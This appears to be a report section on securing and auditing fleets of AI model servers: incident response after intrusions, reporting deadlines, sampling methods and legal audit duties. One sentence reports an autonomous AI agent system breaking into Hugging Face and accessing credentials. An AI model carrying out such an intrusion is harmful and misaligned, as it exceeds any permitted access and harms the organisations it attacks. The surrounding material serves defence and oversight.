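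One method estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply. A trusted computer sends a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The chip's holder can add a delay to make it seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone has extracted the signing key and put it in another machine.

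China's objection was about control as well as tracking. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. A company outside China might object for similar reasons. Location data could reveal a confidential site, a faulty reading could lead to a smuggling accusation, and the chipmaker could be ordered by its government to switch off a machine the customer had paid for.

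NVIDIA replied in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden control would give hackers a single weakness to attack in every chip. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip from the 1990s designed to let the government decrypt messages. Researchers found flaws in that chip. In his view, features that find or wipe a lost phone are different because the owner chooses to use them.

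The risk of hacking is a strong argument against a universal shutdown command, because anyone who stole the signing key could disable hospitals and banks at once. It is a weaker argument against a location check, which would give a thief information but no control. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose both, because foreign customers may buy elsewhere. Outsiders would struggle to verify its denial because they can't easily examine every circuit in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

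A ban on shutdown hardware would not remove the customer's fear of being cut off. Anthropic's request to AWS in June 2026 required only an instruction to a cloud company, not a special chip. At customer sites, Google's Gemini software stops working without regular contact, and Google reserves the right to shut down some unsupported installations. However, the customer can read these conditions before signing and can usually install another model on hardware it owns, which would be impossible if the chips themselves stopped running.

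A customer that accepts remote shutdown can ask for limits on it, such as written reasons, a notice period except in emergencies, and a requirement that a second organisation sign the command. The second signature protects against a mistake or a stolen key at the first organisation, but it offers little protection against a government order if both organisations are in the same country.

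## Responding to a compromised server

When an intruder takes control of a model server, the developer has to stop the damage without destroying the evidence of how the attack happened. If the server is on a partner cloud or at a customer site, the developer needs the partner's or customer's help to do both.

### The order of work

1. The request router stops sending prompts to the server, and an administrator cuts its network connections. The server stays switched on, because a restart would erase anything the intruder kept only in memory.
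2. Engineers copy the memory, the disk and the logs.
3. The developer withdraws the server's access to the weights key and cancels every password, API key and certificate that the intruder could have read there.
4. It uses the inventory to find other servers with the same flaw, and searches them for traces of the same intruder.
5. Someone erases the server and rebuilds it from a trusted image, a signed copy of the approved software with the flaw fixed.
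6. The developer checks the rebuilt server's attestation report, settings, user accounts and answers to probe prompts.
7. The server returns to service, with a small share of the traffic at first.
8. The developer notifies customers and authorities. This has to start early, because some legal deadlines run from the moment it learns of the incident.

Evidence is harder to preserve on a confidential virtual machine because any copy of its memory taken from outside is encrypted. Engineers have to use software inside the machine, which the intruder may have altered, or rely on logs that the server sent elsewhere before the attack. If the server shuts down 30 minutes after losing its attestation heartbeat, engineers should leave the heartbeat connection open when they isolate it, or finish copying within those 30 minutes.

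Withdrawing the weights key stops the server from loading the weights again, but doesn't affect weights it has already decrypted. The server can keep using those unless a failed heartbeat shuts it down, and an intruder who controls the software may be able to block the shutdown. If the intruder could have read the key, the developer also has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key and delete the old encrypted copies.

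Other credentials are worth cancelling on the first day, even if a thief has already tried them. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz traced two stolen company keys and found that someone had tested each within 30 minutes. One key was used for about 800,000 calls to Bedrock in 30 hours, starting on the fourth day, and the other for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours after a week. Use of the two keys cost more than $100,000 at list prices, nearly all of which a first-day cancellation would have prevented.

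Stolen keys keep working after an intruder is removed, until someone cancels them. The hosting platform Railway evicted an intruder in October 2026, one day after the break-in, but thieves still ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges on AI keys stolen from its customers, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The intruder had started with a credential meant only for tasks such as uploading containers, but another internal system accepted it as proof of a trusted program. Engineers therefore need to check which systems accept a stolen credential, whatever its intended use.

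### Why a patch does not end an intrusion

A patch closes the way an intruder got in, but the intruder may have already added another. In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, through a web app whose login check had failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attacker also added an SSH key, which lets its holder log in remotely. Repairing the login check would not have disabled the SSH key.

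Some upgrades preserve an attacker's additions. In November 2026, an attacker used GL.iNet's own management service to install malware on the company's routers and remote-control devices. GL.iNet fixed the service and released firmware that it claims removes the malware without a factory reset. But according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a consultancy that manages many of these devices found that upgrading one while keeping its settings also kept its password file and SSH keys. The consultancy also found an unrelated backdoor on 49 routers, which someone had been installing in batches since September 2025.

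Restoring a model server from last month's backup could also restore a backdoor that was already there when the backup was made. The administrator should instead install a signed release and re-enter the settings from the approved record. Erasing the disk doesn't affect firmware, so someone also has to reinstall the firmware and compare its hash with the approved one, or replace the machine.

Operators should rebuild a compromised server before issuing new credentials. In June 2026, an attacker used a flaw in the controls of Phala, a company that offers confidential cloud computing, to add a start-up script to customers' virtual machines. The script copied their secrets to the attacker's server. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) announced a patch the same day but still advised affected customers to replace their machines, and to do so before replacing their secrets, because the script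 could have copied new ones at the next restart.

The developer can also test whether someone is still reading prompts on a rebuilt server by sending it prompts that contain unique fake credentials and links. If anyone uses one, someone has seen that prompt. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million such prompts to AI hosts. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake AWS keys and tried some within hours, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. If nobody uses the fake credentials or links, the server may still be compromised, because a careful intruder could leave them alone.

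### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells access to open models that it runs on confidential servers. In its 9 November incident report, NEAR AI (2026) says an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure.

On 8 November, the attacker could have read requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded email addresses, names and some plan and balance details for about 100 users of Private Chat, which NEAR AI had already deprecated. The attacker took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the confidential environment, and could read logs containing two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

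Most of the confirmed losses therefore came from old services that were still running. If the company had shut them down earlier, the attacker could still have watched live requests but would have found far less stored data.

NEAR AI ended all active sessions, cancelled administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' tokens and took Private Chat offline. It installed a fix on every inference server, then replaced its remaining credentials. It also paused its cloud service during the investigation, according to The Block. By 9 November the service was running again, and the company had contacted the users whose accounts or agents it knew the attacker had reached.

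The company has not disclosed when the attacker got in, how it noticed the intrusion, how many requests the attacker could have read, or how the attacker moved from the inference server to the other systems. It calls its forensic review complete, but describes the losses as those its "investigation to date" has confirmed. A day or so is a short time for such a review, so the known losses may grow.

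NEAR AI reported the flaw to SGLang's maintainers, which suggests that the maintainers hadn't known about it. If so, no patching schedule would have prevented the break-in. The company at least didn't have to worry about stolen weights, since anyone can already download the weights of open models. A developer with secret weights would have had to assume that the attacker had copied them.

### Why protected memory did not help

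Encrypted memory keeps out the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and anyone with privileged access to the machine, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

The attacker at NEAR AI was already inside the protected environment. Code that an attacker runs through SGLang can access the same decrypted memory as SGLang itself, because the processor cannot distinguish between them. Attestation might not have helped either. NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration so that outsiders can verify what its servers run, but a customer who checked on 8 November could have correctly confirmed that the server was running the approved engine, even though that engine was vulnerable.

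Other limits could reduce the damage from the next flaw of this kind. An intruder has fewer ways to send prompts or weights out if the engine can connect only to its own gateway, and a harder time reaching other systems if the server holds no credentials for them.

### What the developer can do in each place

| Place | Fastest action | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Disconnect them within minutes | Data that has already left |
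| Partner cloud | Ask the cloud company to stop them | The machines and their logs |
| Connected customer site | Withdraw the weights key | Evidence on the machine, unless the customer shares it |
| Disconnected site | Telephone the person responsible, then send staff or a drive | Any confirmation beyond that person's word |
| Edge device | Turn off the model through the app | Devices that are offline |
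| Open weights | Publish a warning and corrected files | Every copy that others hold |

Operators that manage customers' machines remotely can often act quickly. NVIDIA itself replaced the SSH keys on customers' virtual machines after an intrusion at Brev, its cloud platform for programmers, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. Other operators depend on a supplier. On 24 October 2026, an intruder reached tens of thousands of Fireworks AI's files through an outside cloud company that hosts its servers, as UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports, citing Bloomberg.

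A developer cannot recall open weights, because deleting a file from the download site only stops new downloads. The developer can publish a warning, but many operators will never see it. A useful warning gives the hash of the affected file, so that operators can check their own copies, and explains which settings or engine versions make the problem worse.

If the break-in is at the download site, the developer should check the published files against its own hashes. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, where many developers publish open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models.

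### The first day in the invented fleet

Suppose a cloud server in the invented fleet sets off an alarm by sending data to an unknown address. The developer operates six of the ten cloud regions (420 servers), and a partner cloud operates the other four (280 servers). All 1,000 servers in the fleet run the same engine. The connected sites have a 30-minute heartbeat limit, and their contracts allow the developer to withdraw keys during an attack.

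| Time since the alarm | What happens | Servers stopped so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The developer isolates the suspect server | 1 |
| 1 hour | Engineers confirm the intrusion, and the developer stops its own regions | 420 |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | The 240 servers at connected sites have failed their checks and shut down | 660 |
| 3 hours | The partner cloud stops its servers | 940 |
| 24 hours | Staff at 11 of the 15 disconnected sites have switched off their servers | 984 |

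The developer can stop 660 servers on its own, but it needs the partner cloud to stop 280 and customers to stop 60. By the end of the day, 16 servers at four disconnected sites are still running because nobody there has answered the phone. If the small model on the 20,000 edge devices has the same flaw, an app can turn it off, though about 200 of the devices are offline.

The two-hour wait for the partner cloud is probably more dangerous than the longer wait at the disconnected sites, because outsiders can send requests to the cloud servers. An emergency contact and an agreed procedure at the cloud company could shorten the two-hour wait.

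Stopping all the servers also leaves every customer without the model. If engineers find that the attack needs image input, for example, they could rebuild some servers with images turned off and restore text service that evening. Turning images off on the existing servers wouldn't be enough, because the developer doesn't yet know which of them the intruder has entered.

### Telling customers and authorities

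Customers need details quickly because only they know which secrets were in their prompts. Phala disclosed another intrusion in autumn 2026. An attacker had compromised a server that handled requests from OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that the attacker was on the server on 21 and 22 October and possibly until 8 November. Customers can use those dates to work out which passwords to replace. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises anyone who has sent secrets through outside AI hosts since July to replace those secrets.

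Several laws also set deadlines for telling authorities:

| Rule | Whom it binds | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | When the maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
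| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones | When the developer learns of a serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that signed it | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
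| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | When it learns of a breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours |

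The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a final report, due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident. The Act covers products, so it applies more clearly to an engine installed at a customer site than to a model that customers use only through the cloud. Volunteers who maintain a free engine are generally not manufacturers under the Act, but a company that sells a product containing the engine is. The developer's reporting deadlines could therefore start when a break-in at another company reveals that attackers are exploiting a flaw in an engine the developer also ships.

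The EU code and California's law differ on when a developer must report stolen weights. The EU code treats the theft as a serious security breach, which signatories must report within five days. California's law covers the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that knew of no injuries would probably not have to report it there.

In the invented incident, engineers confirm the intrusion one hour after the alarm, so the early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is due at hour 25. The developer has to send the warning before reaching the last four disconnected sites, but can add what it learns there to the 72-hour notice. If the bank's prompts contained clients' details, the bank has its own 72-hour deadline, which generally starts when the developer tells it about the intrusion. If the developer waits a day to call, the bank can still meet that deadline, but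 its clients' details are exposed for another day before it can act.

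## Auditing the whole fleet

After an intrusion like the one in the invented fleet, the developer will tell customers and regulators that it has fixed every server. An audit tests such a claim against evidence and produces a written conclusion for people who don't want to rely on the operator's word. Monitoring, by contrast, runs continuously and mainly helps the operator notice problems.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent third parties to audit the leading AI developers, with deep access to non-public information. They warn that changes to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days. They therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true, which requires monitoring. If an auditor finds that the bank's engine accepts requests only from its own gateway, that finding should lapse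 on the day monitoring detects the engine accepting requests from another address.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

Suppose a developer claims that every server is on its list, runs an approved version, received security fixes in time and applies the safety filters.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every server is on the list | All machines in cloud bills, GPU purchase records and the log of released weights keys are also on the list | An unlisted machine that holds the weights |
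| Every server runs an approved version | Attestation reports that answer the auditor's own challenges and match approved hashes | An unknown hash |
| Every server received fixes in time | Attestation reports from before the deadline that already contain the fixed version | A report from after the deadline that still contains the old version |
| Every server applies the filters | The filter blocks a harmless test request by every route to the model | The engine answers the test request, or processes more prompts than the filter checked |

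The developer has to word its claims exactly before the audit starts. Patching a server "in time" could mean within 14 days of the developer releasing a fix or within 14 days of someone publishing the flaw, and a developer that picks the definition afterwards can choose the one it meets. Timing is also hard to check later, because a server running engine 4.3 today looks the same whether it received the fix on day 3 or day 40. The auditor should record the claim as unproven for any server without dated reports.

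### Who could have falsified the evidence

An auditor can rank evidence by what someone would have to do to fake it. The table starts with the weakest.

| Evidence | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|
| Operator's statement | Whoever writes it |
| Operator's log | An administrator who can edit the file |
| Signed log | An administrator who gets a false entry into the log before the software signs it, or who has the signing key |
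| Attestation report | Someone who has extracted a signing key from a chip, or the chip's maker |
| Test that the auditor ran | An operator who recognises the test and sends it to a different server |

The order is only a guide. A test result applies only to the moment of the test, so a claim about last March still depends on logs and old attestation reports. The operator may also hand over only the reports that passed, so the auditor should ask for a report from every server for every week.

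At the bank, weaker evidence would have misled an auditor about the filter. The administrator would have said in good faith that the filter was on, its log would have shown blocked requests, and an attestation report could have confirmed that it was the approved version. But prompts could bypass the filter, which the auditor would have found by sending a test request directly to the engine.

### How many servers to check

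Suppose 10 of the invented fleet's 1,000 model servers break the rules and the auditor checks a random sample of 258. The chance that the first server drawn is one of the 990 good ones is 990/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 989/999, and so on. The chance that all 258 are good is

(990/1,000) × (989/999) × … × (733/743) = 5.0%

so the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. The necessary sample depends heavily on how many servers break the rules:

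| Servers that break the rules | Sample with a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

A clean sample cannot prove a claim about "every server", because a single bad server outside the sample would make the claim false. If all 258 sampled servers pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 10 of the 1,000 break the rules. A claim such as "at least 99% of servers run an approved version" is therefore much easier to audit.

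If all ten bad servers are among the 60 at disconnected sites, 15 servers drawn from that group are enough. The chance of missing all ten is (50/60) × (49/59) × … × (36/46), or 4.2%. The random sample of 258 would have contained about 15 disconnected servers, and the other 243 checks would have found nothing. But the auditor needs a reason to suspect the disconnected sites, because 15 checks there provide no evidence about the other 940 servers.

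Faults also tend to cluster by site, since one administrator usually looks after all four servers at a site. If every server at one site has the same fault, checking one server at each of the 15 disconnected sites will find it. Fifteen servers drawn at random from the 60 would cover only about ten sites and could miss it.

### When the list is incomplete

These calculations assume that the auditor samples from a complete list. If the operator leaves out all ten bad servers, the auditor can check all 990 that remain and find nothing wrong. If the operator leaves out only eight of the bad servers, a sample of 258 has a 45% chance of including at least one of the other two. Even an honest operator can leave out bad servers, since inventories often omit test machines and forgotten servers.

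The auditor therefore also has to pick machines from other records and check whether they are on the list. Suppose the fleet has 1,050 servers and the list leaves out 50. If the auditor picks 60 machines at random from complete purchase records, there is a 95% chance that at least one is not on the list. The log of keys released to decrypt model weights is another good source, though it would not show a test machine to which an engineer had copied decrypted weights.

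### A visit to a disconnected site

A ministry that has four of the disconnected servers may require weeks of security checks before an auditor can enter, and applying for clearance at just one site would reveal the auditor's choice. The auditor can instead get clearance for all 15 sites at the start of the year, pick some at random and tell the ministry on the morning of the visit, provided the contract allows this.

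In the server room, the auditor compares serial numbers with the list and follows the power and network cables to look for unlisted machines. The auditor chooses two of the four servers only after this check, by rolling dice, so that nobody could have prepared those two. If staff say that a chosen server is under repair, it counts as a failure until the auditor has examined it. Otherwise an operator could keep every altered server from being examined by saying it was under repair.

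The ministry is unlikely to let a visitor connect a laptop to its servers and then take the laptop home. The auditor can bring a paper list of approved hashes and a small checking device that stays in the building. The device sends each chosen server a new challenge, and the auditor compares the server's signed report with the list. The server's attested software also rehashes the weights, which takes a little over eight minutes for a terabyte at 2 gigabytes a second.

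These checks establish what the servers are running that day. For the months since the last visit, the auditor needs a sealed log, in which each entry (a restart, an update, a new administrator) includes a hash of the entry before it. The auditor recalculates the chain up to the last visit and compares the result with the hash written down then. If anyone has changed an entry from before that visit, the two hashes will differ. The attested software has to sign each entry, or an operator could rewrite those made since the visit and calculate new hashes. It also has to number the entries with a hardware counter that only goes up, or an operator could delete the most recent ones.

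The auditor then sends probe prompts and the filter's test request from an employee's ordinary computer, and tries to reach the engine directly from another machine on the network. Finally, the auditor checks the seals and looks inside a server for circuit boards added between the memory and the motherboard. Researchers have used such boards to attack confidential virtual machines. The ministry reads the auditor's notes before they leave the building, so it helps if the notes contain little more than hashes and results.

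### What existing schemes examine

AI companies often show customers a certificate or an auditor's report, but these usually cover something different from the four claims.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Partner clouds | Customer sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, a report by an accounting firm | Security controls at one company: their design and, in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over several months | Often only in the cloud company's own report | Usually not |
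| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | Whether a company has a working system for managing AI risks | How the company manages its suppliers, not the suppliers' machines | Only if the company includes them in the certificate's scope |
| FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation for cloud services | Security controls within a defined boundary, with repeated assessments and vulnerability scans | Yes, if the model service is inside the boundary | Generally not; the agency authorises systems in its own buildings |
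| Audits that Brundage and colleagues propose | Safety and security across a developer's whole organisation, including its hardware | Possible | Possible |

A developer's SOC 2 report can leave out the cloud company's controls and refer readers to that company's own report. It can also list controls that customers must operate themselves. The bank could therefore receive clean reports from both the developer and the cloud company even though neither company's auditor had looked at the four servers in the bank's building.

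An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a developer has a procedure for approving changes and checks whether that procedure works. An assessor may look at a few records to confirm this, but does not normally check which engine a particular server runs. FedRAMP comes closest to a fleet audit because the provider must keep an inventory and scan it regularly. For all three schemes, customers should read the scope description before the conclusion.

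Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and soon moving the leading companies to the second. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. Auditing a whole fleet would be even harder, because cloud companies and customers could also deceive the auditor.

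### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

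The auditor must assess whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, describe material deviations, examine internal controls and explain the method used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The Act's rules for developers and auditors do not mention partner clouds or customer sites. A developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures "unreleased" weights. Neither the Act nor the EU's code of practice, which uses the same term, defines "unreleased", so the framework may not have to cover the weights in a commercial fleet. But the developer must comply with whatever its framework contains. If the developer promises to protect weights on customers' premises, the auditor has to check that it does, so a developer with a vaguer framework could have an easier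 audit.

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. The law does not itself require developers to have an audit. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reports.

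President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

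The accord's controls have to work "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and that could include servers at partner clouds. But of the large cloud companies that rent out other developers' models, only Google signed. Amazon and Microsoft did not, so an auditor who wanted to examine Claude on Bedrock would need a contractual right to do so. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if that rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord probably does not qualify, because it is not binding.

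The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, for instance through an API. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

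The European Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), those companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, and the Commission separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security. The security questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models already on the market. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) describes the first set more broadly, as covering safety, security and how the companies train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

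These requests are a step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The developer writes the answers, so the requests are not audits. The Commission can inspect a provider's premises only for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model, and a bank's server room would not normally be the provider's premises. The Commission still calls technical talks with developers its first choice, and it may lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

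### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Checking a server in the cloud may take minutes, but a site visit takes days. A random sample of 258 servers from the invented fleet would include machines at about 52 of the 75 customer sites. If each visit cost $10,000, the total would be $520,000, or about 0.1% of $500 million, the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. The largest developers could afford that. Attesting all 940 connected servers remotely and visiting only the 15 disconnected sites would reduce the cost of visits to $150,000. This would miss a physical attack at a connected site, so the auditor should visit a few of those as well. Customers would also have to provide someone to accompany the auditor.

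A related objection is that audits could be poor value because nobody has agreed how to do them. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who testified in favour of the bill at the same hearing, argued that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. Bennett's objection is serious for broad judgements, such as whether a developer manages catastrophic risk well, but much weaker for the four fleet claims, because two competent auditors should agree on whether a hash is on the approved list.

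Developers also worry that an auditor could leak trade secrets or give attackers a list of weak points. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on site, without copying them or taking notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. These measures make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. For a fleet audit, a sensible minimum is to let the auditor keep the hashes, test results and server numbers, which reveal little about how the model works.

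The objection that auditors depend on the companies that pay them is harder to answer. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. California bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing. But an Illinois developer still chooses its auditor, and an auditor who reports too many failures may not get next year's contract.

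Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, though these proposals would restrict those organisations too. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One option is for developers to pay into a fund, which a regulator would use to pay the auditors it assigns.

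An auditor has more reason to be lenient when checking the servers of whoever is paying for the audit. An auditor hired by the developer has little reason to be lenient with the bank, since the developer wants to know whether its weights are safe there, but has more reason to overlook an unlisted test machine in the developer's own offices. An auditor hired by the bank would have the opposite incentives, so the developer and the bank could each pay for an audit of the other.
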